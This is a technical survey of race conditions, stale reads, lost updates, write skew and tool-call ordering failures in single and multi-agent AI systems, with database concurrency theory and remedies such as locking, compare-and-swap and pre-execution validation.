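# Ordering and Concurrency Hazards in Multi-Step and Multi-Agent AI Execution

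## Agents, tool calls and concurrent access

A concurrency hazard, which programmers call a race condition, is a fault that appears only when two pieces of work overlap in time. Each piece is correct when it runs alone, but together they can produce a wrong result because nothing controls the order or timing of their steps. Operating systems and databases have had to deal with race conditions for as long as they have served several users at once. Race conditions now also arise with AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as editing a file, querying a database or restarting a server, and then looking at the results. Several agents often work on the same files or systems at the same time, while people and ordinary programs also change those systems. Even a single agent can cause errors if it runs steps that depend on one another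 in the wrong order or at the same time.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to run an operation outside the model. The software first sends the model its context, which contains the instructions, the user's messages and everything that has happened so far. The model generates some reasoning and then one or more tool calls. The software runs them, adds the results to the context and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model stops making tool calls.

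*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for coordinating parallel agents, describes an agent's context as append-only, meaning that each step adds to the end of the history and changes nothing earlier. This lets the servers reuse computation they have already done on the unchanged part. A value that the agent read from a file at its third step is therefore still in the context at its fortieth. If someone has changed the file since then, the change will not appear in the context unless the agent reads the file again or the software sends a notice. An agent that keeps using the old value is relying on a stale read.

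Whether state can go stale in this way depends on who else can change it. The position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's local state, which only that agent can modify directly, from the state of its environment. The agent's context is local, while a code repository is part of the environment. So is the agent's own mailbox, because other agents write to it. Anything outside the agent's context that others can change is shared state.

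According to Yang and colleagues, tools execute in milliseconds, but the model inference between reading shared state and acting on it takes seconds to minutes. In their example, agent A reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a module that calls one of them, `f_A`. While A is still generating text, agent B renames `f_A` to `func_A`. Judged separately, both agents complete their tasks correctly, but the program no longer runs because A's module calls the old name.

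The inference window is the time between reading some state and acting on it. The longer the window, the more likely the state is to change before the action. Suppose that other parties change a given file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that a change falls within a window of length *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/600), with *t* in seconds. This is about 8 in a million for a conventional program with a gap of five milliseconds, and about 9.5 per cent for an agent that thinks for a minute. A flaw that goes unnoticed for years in the conventional program can therefore cause errors daily in the agent.

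### Reads, blind writes and read-modify-writes

A tool call that only reads shared state cannot corrupt it. Among calls that change the state, Lyu and colleagues distinguish blind writes, which set a value regardless of what it replaces, from read-modify-writes, whose effect depends on the existing state. Overwriting a configuration key or deleting an entry is a blind write. Appending a line to a log or creating a record to which the server assigns the next free number is a read-modify-write.

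The practical test for a read-modify-write is idempotence. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice in a row leaves the same state as performing it once. Setting a key to "off" twice is the same as setting it once, whereas two requests to create a record produce two records. The test doesn't settle every case, because a partial update that merges a few fields into a record builds on the old state but is still idempotent. Lyu and colleagues class such updates as read-modify-writes to be safe.

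A change can move from one class to the other depending on how the tool expresses it. Suppose an agent needs to add 10 to a counter standing at 100. If the tool offers "add 10", the store does the sum and concurrent additions all count, but a request sent twice by mistake adds 20. Services guard against that with idempotency keys, identifiers that let them detect a repeat. If the tool offers only "set to", the agent must read 100, work out 110 and send "set to 110". An immediate repeat is harmless, but the agent has split a read-modify-write into a read and a blind write, with an inference window in between.

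### Two agents and a counter

Suppose agent A adds 10 to that counter and agent B adds 5, each by reading its value and then setting a new one. The counter should end at 115. Because each agent must read before it writes, the four steps can happen in six possible orders.

| Order of steps | A writes | B writes | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 110 | 115 | 115 |
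| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 115 | 105 | 115 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 110 | 105 | 105 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 110 | 105 | 105 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 110 | 105 | 110 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 110 | 105 | 110 |

When two agents each read and then write the same data, their operations can occur in six orders. In four of them, both agents read before either writes, so the later write erases the earlier one, which is called a lost update. The six orders are not equally likely. If the agents start a second apart and each takes a minute between reading and writing, a lost update is almost certain.

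Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their textbook on database concurrency, describe a bank account holding $1,000. Two customers deposit $100 and $100,000 at about the same time, and the account ends at $1,100, even though nothing crashes and the deposit program contains no error. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes a recent case in which two instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each created a database migration (a script that alters the structure of a database) numbered 267, and the second file silently overwrote the first.

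### Linearizability

*Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) gives the standard definition of correct behavior for a shared store, which can be used to judge whether the store is at fault for the lost update. A history is the sequence of events in a concurrent run, in which each operation appears twice, once when a process invokes it and once when the response comes back. Two operations are concurrent if neither had returned before the other began. A history is linearizable if its operations can be arranged one after another so that three things hold: every process gets the same responses as in the real run, every response is correct for an object used by one caller at a time, and any operation that finished before another began still comes first. An operation with no response by the end of the history may be treated as having taken effect or not, whichever makes the arrangement work.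 Less formally, each operation appears to happen at a single instant between its start and its end.

In the third row of the table, A reads 100, B reads 100, A sets 110, and B sets 105. This history is linearizable because both reads returned the current value and both writes took effect immediately and in order. A's update is still lost. Linearizability covers single operations, and nothing in the history marks A's read and write as belonging together.

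One fix is to combine the pair into a single operation. In a queue that Herlihy and Wing analyse, each process that adds an item uses an atomic increment, which raises a shared index and returns its old value in one indivisible step. This reserves a slot that no other process can get. A similar shared counter would have given Meiklejohn's agents the numbers 267 and 268.

Compare-and-swap is more general. The caller sends the value it expects to find together with the new one, and the store writes the new value only if the current value matches the expected one. Suppose both agents have read 100. A sends "if 100, then 110" and succeeds. B sends "if 100, then 105", and the store rejects it because the counter is now 110. B reads again, recomputes and sends "if 110, then 115". No update is lost, but B has to compute its value twice. The comparison can miss a change if the value has changed and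 then changed back, which is harmless for a sum but may matter for a decision. Stores therefore often compare a version number that only increases.

### Tasks that touch several objects

Compare-and-swap on one item does not prevent conflicts that span several items. Herlihy and Wing give a history with two registers, *x* and *y*, both 0 at the start. A reads *x* and B reads *y*, and both get 0. Then B tries to write 1 to *x* and A tries to write 1 to *y*. Each register on its own has a valid history of one read followed by one write. But no order of the two tasks explains both reads, because if A's whole task had come first, B would have read 1 from *y*, and if B's had come first, A would have read 1 from *x*.

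Another result in the same paper is that linearizability is local, meaning that a system is linearizable exactly when each object in it is. The two registers together are linearizable. Locality lets engineers build and check each object separately, but combining correct objects never produces a guarantee about groups of operations.

Serializability is the guarantee for transactions, which are groups of operations meant to take effect as one unit. A transaction ends in either a commit, which makes its effects permanent, or an abort, which undoes them. Papadimitriou (1979), in *The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates*, defines a run as serializable if its overall effect is as though the users had taken turns, in some order, each executing an entire transaction indivisibly. His simplest example of a run that isn't serializable is two users incrementing a counter. His model also fits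 an agent fairly well, because a transaction reads one set of items (the read set), performs a "possibly lengthy local computation" and then updates another set (the write set).

The match with a serial order must hold for any starting values and whatever the transactions compute. If agent B were adding 0, losing its update would do no harm, but the run would still be non-serializable. In *Serializability Theory*, the second chapter of their book, Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman make the related assumption that any value a transaction writes may depend on everything it has read before. This is often too cautious for conventional code, since one can inspect the program to see what it uses, but it is about right for a language model, because anything in the context may influence the next tool call.

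Serializability lets people reason about one transaction at a time. If each transaction, run alone, leaves the data consistent, then so does any serial sequence of them, and so does any run equivalent to one. Serializability also prevents errors that don't involve a lost write. In another of the textbook's examples, one program adds up two accounts holding $200 each while a second moves $100 between them. The first program reads one account after the withdrawal and the other before the deposit, so it prints $300 instead of $400. An agent that reads twenty files while another agent is refactoring them can make the same kind of error, because it may see some files before the change and others after.

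Serializability does not determine the order of transactions, however. Running A then B is as correct as running B then A, even if the results differ, so a user who cares about the order must wait for the first transaction to commit before submitting the second. Even waiting is not always enough, because plain serializability allows an equivalent order that puts the later transaction first. Strict serializability prevents this by preserving the real-time order of transactions that did not overlap. Linearizability is the special case of strict serializability in which every transaction is one operation on one object. Some work needs none of these guarantees. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman mention statistical averages over large, constantly changing data, where an occasional inconsistent read makes little difference.

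### Dependencies and the precedence graph

Testing whether a run was serializable by comparing it with every serial order takes up to *n*! comparisons for *n* transactions. Papadimitriou proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is most probably no efficient test. Database systems therefore rely on a narrower property that is easy to check.

Two operations from different transactions conflict if they touch the same item and at least one of them is a write. Each conflict creates a dependency, which fixes the order of the two transactions in any equivalent serial run. In a write-read dependency, T2 reads a value that T1 wrote, so T1 comes first. In a write-write dependency, T2 overwrites what T1 wrote, so T1 again comes first. In a read-write dependency, T2 overwrites an item that T1 has read. T1 read the older value, so it must come first even if it finishes last. This last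 dependency is the difficult one for agents, because the overwrite happens after the read and the reading agent gets no sign of it.

The precedence graph (called the serialization graph in the textbook) has a node for each committed transaction and an arrow for each dependency. A run is conflict-serializable exactly when this graph has no cycle. Without a cycle, one can list the transactions so that every arrow points forward, and running them one at a time in that order keeps every conflicting pair in its original order. A cycle rules out any such list because some transaction would have to come before itself.

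In the bad orders of the counter, both agents read before either writes. A's read precedes B's write, which gives an arrow from A to B, and B's read precedes A's write, which gives an arrow from B to A, so the two arrows form a cycle.

A cycle can be harmless, but only when the run includes blind writes, which overwrite a value without first reading it. Suppose T1 reads a setting, T2 overwrites it, T1 writes its own new value, and T3 then overwrites that. The graph has a cycle between T1 and T2 because T1 read the setting before T2 wrote it, and T2 wrote it before T1 did. Yet the result is the same as running T1, T2 and T3 in turn, since in both cases T1 reads the original value and T3's value survives. A method that requires an acyclic graph will reject some harmless runs of this kind, but checking for cycles is fast enough to be practical.

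### Snapshot isolation and write skew

Many databases offer snapshot isolation, which is slightly weaker than serializability. Yang and colleagues place it directly below serializable in their ranking of the usual levels of protection. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads from a copy of the data as it stood when the transaction began. When a transaction tries to commit, the database aborts it if another transaction that committed in the meantime wrote any of the same items. Two agents incrementing the counter are safe, since both write the same item and the second to commit has to start over. The program that added up two accounts is also safe, because its snapshot contains either the whole transfer or none of it.

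A commit check that compares only write sets misses write skew. Suppose a service runs on two servers and at least one must stay on. Agent A is assigned to cut costs on the first server and agent B on the second. Each reads the state of both servers, sees that the other one is running, and switches off its own. Their write sets don't overlap, so the check finds no conflict and both servers end up off. If the agents had run one after the other, the second would have seen that only its own server was on and left it running.

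Each agent has read an item that the other later changed, so the precedence graph contains two read-write dependencies that form a cycle. Herlihy and Wing's two registers show the same pattern. Any method that compares only what agents write will miss this failure, including the common-sense rule of giving each agent its own files to edit.

### Two-phase locking and optimistic control

Two-phase locking (2PL) prevents cycles by making transactions wait. A transaction takes a read lock on an item before reading it, and several transactions can hold read locks on the same item at once. Before writing, it takes a write lock, which prevents other transactions from holding any lock on the item. Once it has released any lock, it may not take another. *Two Phase Locking*, the third chapter of the same textbook, explains why this last rule prevents cycles. An arrow from T1 to T2 in the precedence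 graph means that T1 released a lock before T2 obtained one, so a cycle would require T1 to release a lock and later obtain another. Bernstein and Newcomer (2000), in *Locking*, credit the original proof to Eswaran and colleagues in 1976. Almost all implementations keep every lock until the transaction ends, which is stricter than the rule requires. The drawback of 2PL is deadlock, which can happen even with the counter. Both agents take a read lock and then need the write lock, but neither can get it while the other holds its read lock. The scheduler detects this by a timeout, or by finding a cycle in a record of which transactions are waiting for which others. It then aborts one transaction and undoes its writes so that the other can proceed.

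Optimistic concurrency control (OCC) avoids waiting for locks. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) describes the original scheme, in which a transaction begins with a read phase, reading freely and making its changes on private copies. In the simplest version of the validation phase that follows, the system checks whether any transaction that committed since this one began wrote data that this one read. If none did, a short write phase makes the private copies public. Otherwise, the system discards them and restarts the transaction. In the counter example, A commits 110, B fails validation because it had read the counter, and B's second attempt produces 115. Deadlock cannot occur, but a transaction can starve if it repeatedly fails validation. Kung and Robinson's remedy is to let that transaction run while all others are barred from committing, which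 they concede amounts to locking the entire database.

Both methods rest on assumptions about time. Locking is tolerable if transactions hold their locks briefly, and the textbook advises keeping transactions short and breaking up long ones. In its section on performance, Y. C. Tay gives a rough limit. With *N* active transactions that each need *k* locks out of *D* items, throughput begins to collapse when *k*²*N*/*D* reaches about 1.5. In this model, which crudely treats every lock as exclusive and every item as equally popular, doubling the number of items that each transaction locks does as much harm as running four times as many transactions.

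OCC assumes that conflicts are rare and that restarting a transaction takes little work. It also assumes that transactions are short, because the system can keep only a limited number of past write sets for comparison. A transaction that reads for too long fails validation because the write sets it must be checked against are gone. Kung and Robinson took such transactions to be "very rare", but agents that read widely and think for minutes run transactions of this kind. Lyu and colleagues also single out the assumption that retrying takes little work as one that does not hold for agents.

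They also reject the assumption that the system can keep unfinished changes separate from the published state or restore the old state. OCC needs private copies it can discard, and 2PL needs to undo the writes of any transaction it aborts to break a deadlock. A database can do both with its own rows, but neither is possible for an email that an agent has already sent.

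## Ordering failures within one agent

A race condition requires two overlapping operations, but only one has to come from an agent. The other can come from a script on a web page, a colleague editing the same calendar, or an unfinished tool call that the same agent made earlier. A single agent can therefore act on stale data, and its own steps can take effect in the wrong order.

### Time of check to time of use

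Acting on a condition that is no longer true is an old fault in operating systems, which security researchers call time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). In the textbook case, a privileged program checks by name that a file is safe to use, then opens it by the same name. If someone makes the name refer to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. The usual defences are to keep a reference to the file itself instead of its name, or to have the operating system check and open the file in one step.

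An agent runs the same risk whenever it looks something up, reasons about it and then acts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found a mean gap of 6.51 seconds between taking a screenshot and sending the resulting click or keystroke. The gaps ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, while a new window or notification can appear in tens of milliseconds.

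### Web pages that change under the agent

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition for agents that operate a web browser. Let *s* be the state of the page when the agent observes it and *s′* its state when the agent's action *a* arrives. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the concrete element or value that *a* refers to in state *s*. A TOCTOU fault occurs when

*s* ≠ *s′* and Bind(*a*, *s*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s′*).

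Pages change all the time, and most changes are harmless because the agent's action still reaches its target. On the Forbes homepage, however, an advertisement can load late and cover the spot where the agent is about to click, so the click opens the advertisement instead.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of page change. UI changes, such as pop-ups and rotating banners, alter which elements are present or where they are. Data changes update a price, a stock level or an account balance without changing the layout. Expiring state, such as a one-time password, puts a time limit on the next step. The formal condition fits UI changes best. A price rise leaves the "buy" button where it was, so the condition holds only if the price counts as part of what the click refers to. An expired password fits the condition even less well.

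To test agents, the group built DynWeb, a benchmark with nine constructed pages and five live websites. The constructed pages change on a fixed schedule, and an automatic test checks the outcome on each. On one page, an agent told to buy a ticket for $600 or less sees a price of $500, which rises to $700 while the agent is planning. The live sites include eBay and Amazon, which have rotating promotions, two pages with live prices, and a shared Google Sheet.

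Seven of the ten open-source agents that Jiang and colleagues tested failed all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) failed every case except the five with UI changes. They passed those five because they name the element they want to click, whereas the other seven click at screen coordinates. If a named element has moved, the click still lands on it, and if the element has gone, the action usually fails with an error. Midscene failed every case even though it reads the page's structure, because it still clicks by coordinates. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a tool that supports both methods, recommends element references for this reason. Anthropic's interface cannot detect an outdated reference, so the developer's software has to detect it and return an error.

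These results show that the agents have no protection, but they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the constructed pages were designed to change at a bad moment. Two of the live cases also use a strict test, in which an agent fails if the share or Bitcoin price it reports has changed since it looked. When quotes update every few seconds, a person reading them aloud would often fail too.

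### Checking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues propose pre-execution validation as a remedy. When the agent observes the page, the software attaches monitors that record added or removed elements and changes to text, relevant attributes and element size. Just before the action, the software checks the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

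They added this check to an OpenAI sample agent that had failed all 14 cases, then ran each case ten times. No run triggered a fault. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and reduced the exposed interval from roughly ten seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, since a warning doesn't change when the agent looks or acts.

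The remaining interval exists because the browser treats the check and the click as separate commands and reports page changes with a slight delay. In a stress test, the group timed page changes to hit this interval and succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with one timing strategy and 3 of 1,000 with another. In their simplified model, planning time is spread evenly over a range, and the best possible success rate is the length of the interval divided by the width of the range. For an interval of 0.13 seconds and planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that maximum is 2.6 per cent, about ten times the measured rates.

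The perfect score needs careful interpretation because it counts cancelled actions as successes. Advertisements and widgets can refresh harmlessly, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this will cause unnecessary pauses. An agent with this safeguard might be unable to act on a page that is never still for ten seconds.

A second check also detects only changes to what it examines. Xu tested a version that compares the screen and the list of open windows before each action. It caught all 180 simulated attacks that altered the visible desktop, but almost none that altered a web page without changing its appearance.

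Eliminating the interval would require browser support. Jiang and colleagues suggest an interface through which an agent submits an action with a precondition, such as the button's identity and position. The browser would perform the action only if the precondition still held, much like a compare-and-swap operation.

### Gaps between tool calls

The same fault can arise when an agent reads a calendar or an account with one tool call and acts on it with the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how many ordinary tasks are open to this fault. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, messaging, travel and office tools, and removed prompt-injection tasks and tasks with only one tool call. The remaining 66 tasks make up their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench. They labelled a task vulnerable by hand if an early call in its reference solution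 read some state, a later call assumed that the state was unchanged, and a change could break that assumption. They found 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable. The label means only that a race is possible, and most tasks that involve looking something up and then acting on it will qualify.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check and then act. It reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so explicit that they left little choice of tools.

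The second defence monitors the sequence of calls. GPT-4o labelled in advance which ordered pairs of tools could form a risky check and use, and the monitor halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. It caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences among the reference solutions and 14 per cent among the plans the agent produced. The labels were based only on tool descriptions, which don't show whether a particular request depends on what the first call returned.

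The third defence, tool fusing, replaces a risky pair with one tool that performs both operations. In the messaging environment, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell only from 12 to 8 per cent, or from about eight tasks to about five. One reason for the small improvement is that fusing applies only to pairs that the monitor has flagged, and the monitor missed at least three quarters of the vulnerable pairs. By the hand labels, 55 of the 66 original plans were vulnerable, so the 12 per cent must come from a different count, but Lilienthal and Hong do not explain how the two relate.

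### A shorter window and no window

Shortening the gap reduces accidental conflicts. If other parties again change the item once every ten minutes on average, cutting the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds lowers the chance of a change within it from about 0.28 per cent to 0.012 per cent. But an agent that performs the operation a million times would still encounter about 117 conflicts at the shorter gap, and the rate rises with the number of people and programs writing to the item. Lilienthal and Hong describe their fused tools as atomic, but the two calls are still 0.07 seconds apart, and nothing in the design they describe prevents another client from writing between them.

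To remove the window between the check and the change, the service that holds the data has to do both in a single operation, as compare-and-swap does. For example, an agent can ask a calendar to move a meeting only if the meeting is still at version 7. If the meeting changes during a long inference, the agent may have to repeat work, but the calendar will reject the request based on the stale version.

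Fusing also requires that the second operation follow mechanically from the first. A fused tool can cancel a booking if its status is "pending", but it can't decide whether an email sounds like a complaint. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide advises developers to combine functions that the model always calls in sequence, though its stated reason is to reduce the model's workload. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* guide describes a more flexible version, in which the model writes a short program that makes a series of dependent calls with no inference between them. The guide recommends this where code can derive each call's arguments from earlier results. For writes and for actions that need approval, it recommends direct calls by default, to keep the point of authorization clear. The technique therefore mainly shortens the gaps between reads, and usually leaves the gap before a write, where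 a stale value does the most damage.

### Several tool calls in one turn

Models often write several tool calls in one turn, for example to read three files. The model must write all the arguments before any call runs, and the surrounding software then determines whether the calls run one at a time or in parallel. Running them in parallel saves time because the agent waits only as long as the slowest call takes, but it is safe only if the calls are independent.

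Not all dependencies between calls are visible in their arguments. *ParaAgent* (2026), which concerns training agents to act in parallel, separates value dependencies from state dependencies. In a value dependency, the later call needs an argument that only the earlier call can supply, such as the ID of a new record. In a state dependency, the later call needs something that the earlier one creates or modifies. For example, uploading a file to a folder called "invoices" requires an earlier call to create that folder. Both calls are complete as written, and nothing in their format shows that one must come first.

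Value dependencies, where one tool call needs another's output as an argument, can also cause ordering failures, even though the model should have to wait for that output before making the second call. In *How to specify sequential tool execution*, a forum thread about the agent framework LangChain, mhgrove describes a model that selected several tools in one response. The framework ran them concurrently, although the second needed the output of the first.

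Two calls can also interfere with each other when neither depends on the other. CLI Agent Spec's *Race Conditions & Concurrency*, a guide to designing command-line tools for agents, gives the example of two parallel commands that each set a different key in the same configuration file. Each command reads and rewrites the whole file, so one can erase the other's setting. This is the lost update from the counter example, with a single agent making both writes.

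Conventional sequential execution runs the calls one at a time, in the order the model wrote them. As *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026) points out, this avoids these collisions and respects most state dependencies without anyone having to identify them. Running some calls in parallel requires knowing which ones conflict. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) have each tool declare its read and write sets as patterns. In their simulated office, `find_events` reads all events, while `update_event` reads and writes one event, so a search and an update in the same turn conflict, but two updates to different events do not. If an argument is still unknown, the pattern covers every possible value. *Concurrency without Model Changes* likewise assumes that tools with no declaration read and write everything. Declarations work well for narrow tools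 such as these, but a general command line can touch almost anything, so an accurate declaration for it would rule out most parallelism.

### Effects in the wrong order

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, shows what happens when the software ignores order. One of the four anomalies the paper formalizes is tool-effect reordering, which occurs when an agent issues at least two writes and they take effect in a different order from the one in which they were issued. This definition also includes harmless swaps between independent writes, so Khan chose a task in which the order matters.

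The test used ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for running tool calls. LangGraph is a popular orchestration framework (software that runs agents and passes state among them). ToolNode starts all the calls from a turn at once. The task had five steps: create a database, run migrations, load reference data, build a search index and enable live traffic. The prompt described the task and the tools but didn't ask for parallel calls.

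| Model | Turns with several calls | Of those, turns with reordered effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 60 | none |

In each case the model wrote the steps in the right order, but they took effect in order of speed, fastest first. When Khan gave every tool the same delay, the steps stayed in order. GPT-4o mini put all five steps into one turn 18 times, and they took effect in the wrong order every time. This is unsurprising, since five calls with random delays would finish in the written order only once in 120 attempts on average. In some runs, the software directed live traffic to a database that did not yet exist.

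The transcript did not show this fault. ToolNode returns results in the order of the original calls, regardless of when each one finished, so all 33 turns with several calls looked correct. A developer who checks only the transcript will miss the fault, and the model won't detect it either because it receives the same list.

Khan's fix is a commit-order sequencer, which starts each call only after the previous one has finished. It produced no reordering in the same 33 turns, which was inevitable because calls that never overlap can't finish out of order. The experiment is more informative about the default behavior, but the tools were simulated with timed delays and none of the three models is recent. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to real deployments, where running migrations on a missing database would normally produce an error. The variation between models still matters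 to developers, because switching models can expose a fault in unchanged software.

Other frameworks let the developer choose. Strands Agents offers both a concurrent executor and a sequential one, and recommends the sequential one when tool order matters.

### When one call fails and the others succeed

Suppose a model writes two calls in one turn, one to copy a file to an archive and one to delete the original. If the software runs them at the same time and the copy fails, the deletion may still succeed, and the file is lost. If the software runs them in order and stops at the first error, a failed copy prevents the deletion. Anthropic requires this for its browser and computer-use tools, and the software must also report each remaining action as not executed. The model planned the later actions assuming the earlier ones would work, so if a click misses its text box, the software should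 not go on to type.

A failure can also depend on timing. In another example from CLI Agent Spec, an agent starts a build and a test together, and both need the same lock file. One command runs normally while the other stops with the message "lock file exists". The agent can't tell from this message whether to wait, retry or delete the lock. The guide recommends a structured error that identifies what holds the lock and how long to wait.

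### What the model providers promise

The developer's own software runs ordinary tools, so neither of the two large providers promises to run calls in a particular order. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* guide states that the interface "doesn't prescribe an execution order". It advises that independent, read-only calls are usually safe to run together, and that tools with side effects, shared state or ordering requirements may be better run in sequence. If a call fails because its prerequisite had not finished, Anthropic advises returning the error and says Claude will issue the call again on its next turn. This doesn't help when a premature call reads an old value and succeeds, because there is no error to return.

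Both providers let developers turn off parallel tool calls. With OpenAI, setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to zero or one call per turn. Anthropic's equivalent, `disable_parallel_tool_use`, allows at most one call per response under the default settings. Developers can also leave parallel calls on and instruct the model to batch only independent calls, but this relies on the model to identify the dependencies.

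Turning off parallel calls restores the order but lengthens the inference window. The model now generates text between consecutive calls, which gives other parties seconds to change what the first call read. Running a batch in its written order also preserves the sequence, without that delay. However, the model writes all the arguments before the first call runs, so any call that should depend on an earlier result still needs a separate turn.

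## Failures when agents share state

When several agents work on the same system, the result can be wrong even if each agent acted on information that was still true at the time. Rechecking just before acting protects a single agent fairly well, but it does not always prevent these errors.

### The canary deployment

Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on Kubernetes, software for running programs across a cluster of machines. A Kubernetes deployment specifies which packaged version of a program (an image) to run and how many copies. A faulty release had put a bad image on three deployments named `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release for `geo`, meaning a trial deployment that later receives a small share of live traffic. Its instructions were to read `geo`'s current image and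 create a new deployment, `geo-canary`, with the same image and no running copies yet.

| Seconds | Event | A's view | B's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bad image is on three deployments | none yet | none yet |
| before 4.5 | A lists all deployments | three need repair | none yet |
| 4.5 | B reads the image of `geo` | three need repair | `geo` uses this image (the bad one) |
| 6.1 | B creates `geo-canary` with that image | three need repair (the canary is missing) | the canary matches `geo` |
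| 8.2 | A restores the correct image on the three | all repaired | the canary matches `geo` (no longer true) |

Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. Because the canary had no running copies, nothing failed and no alarm went off. The bad image would have started serving users at the next release, when the canary received its share of traffic.

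Neither serial order gives this result, because the canary ends up with the correct image in both. If A runs first, B reads and copies the repaired image. If B runs first, A's list contains four deployments with the bad image, and A repairs all four.

The precedence graph has two read-write dependencies. A listed the deployments and B then added one, so A must come before B in any equivalent serial order. B read the image of `geo` and A then overwrote it, so B must also come before A, which creates a cycle. The dependency from A to B is easy to overlook because the canary did not exist when A made its list. It still exists because A's list was the result of a search for all deployments, and a new deployment changes that result. Database researchers call an item that appears in this way a phantom.

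*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in program code. One agent finds no references to the attribute `providing_args` and deletes its definition, while another agent finds the definition and adds a reference to it. The two agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, but the program now refers to an attribute that is no longer defined. Both this case and the canary are examples of write skew.

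If B had checked `geo` again just before creating the canary, it would have found no change, since `geo` still had the bad image at 6.1 seconds. Giving the agents separate areas of responsibility would not have helped either, because they never wrote to the same object. A changed only existing deployments, and B only created a new one.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would not have acted differently. This is convincing up to 8.2 seconds, because neither agent had any sign of the other's work, but less so for A's closing check. The canary was on the list by then, and a more suspicious agent could have compared the canary's image with the one it had just removed. If B had created the canary a little later, though, A could not have seen it.

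The agents ran on a real cluster. A's task came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark of live incidents, but Lyu and colleagues wrote B's task to conflict with it, so the run shows how such a failure happens but not how often. In reruns of the same case, locking, optimistic validation and a notice to B each produced the correct canary, but their overhead differed greatly.

### A catalogue of failures

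Khan gives precise conditions for several kinds of failure. In Khan's model, an agent's operation has a read phase, a generation phase and a write phase. The read phase records the values of some items and the list of available tools, and the write phase puts all the operation's changes into the shared store at one instant. The catalogue contains stale generation, phantom tools, causal cascades, split views and tool-effect reordering, the last of which can happen within one agent. Lost updates come below these as the basic failure of unprotected shared state.

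Lost updates, as in the counter example, can also happen in shared files. Mraz and colleagues describe agents updating separate packages of Django, a web framework. Two of the agents also edited the same test file, and one version silently replaced part of the other. The tests still passed, although one agent's test setup never ran.

Databases can prevent lost updates, but not always with their default settings. *TOKI* (2026), a paper on the long-term memory of agents, reproduced the failure in PostgreSQL. Under read committed, the default isolation level, every run with two or more writers lost an update. As theory predicts, the stricter levels did better. Snapshot isolation prevented lost updates but not write skew, and serializable prevented both. The experiment forced the operations to overlap, so the results show which failures each level allows, not how often they occur.

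Stale generation occurs when another agent changes something during the inference window. Operation *i* by one agent is stale if operation *j* by another agent wrote an item that *i* had read, and

read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*,

and the value that *i* read differs from the value that *j* wrote. In Khan's constructed example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June. Unlike in a lost update, nobody overwrites anything: the new date is still in the shared record, and the error is in the booking. Reading everything from one snapshot would not have helped, because a snapshot can also be out of date by the time the agent writes.

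In the canary case, only A's repair meets Khan's condition, provided the list of deployments counts as an item. The repair is stale because A read the list, B changed it, and A then wrote. B's copy is not stale, because A changed `geo` only after B had written. A monitor that looked only for stale generation would therefore flag A's repair, although the bad image is in the deployment B created.

The condition also includes harmless cases, because it checks only whether the values differ, not whether the new value would have changed the agent's decision. When Khan tested this, the share of mismatches that changed the decision ranged from zero for an agent doing independent work to 100% for an agent assessing the work of others. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. If an audit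 note changes the snapshot's record before the promotion, the version number changes and the agent's information is stale, but the promotion is still safe. If the snapshot instead fails validation during that time, the version number also changes, but the promotion is unsafe.

A phantom tool is one that is available when the agent reads the tool list but gone when the agent calls it. For example, an administrator might withdraw `issue_refund` while a support agent is drafting a refund that uses it. The call will usually return an error, so this failure is easier to notice than a wrong date. Khan's condition does not cover a tool that keeps its name but changes behavior, which could do more damage.

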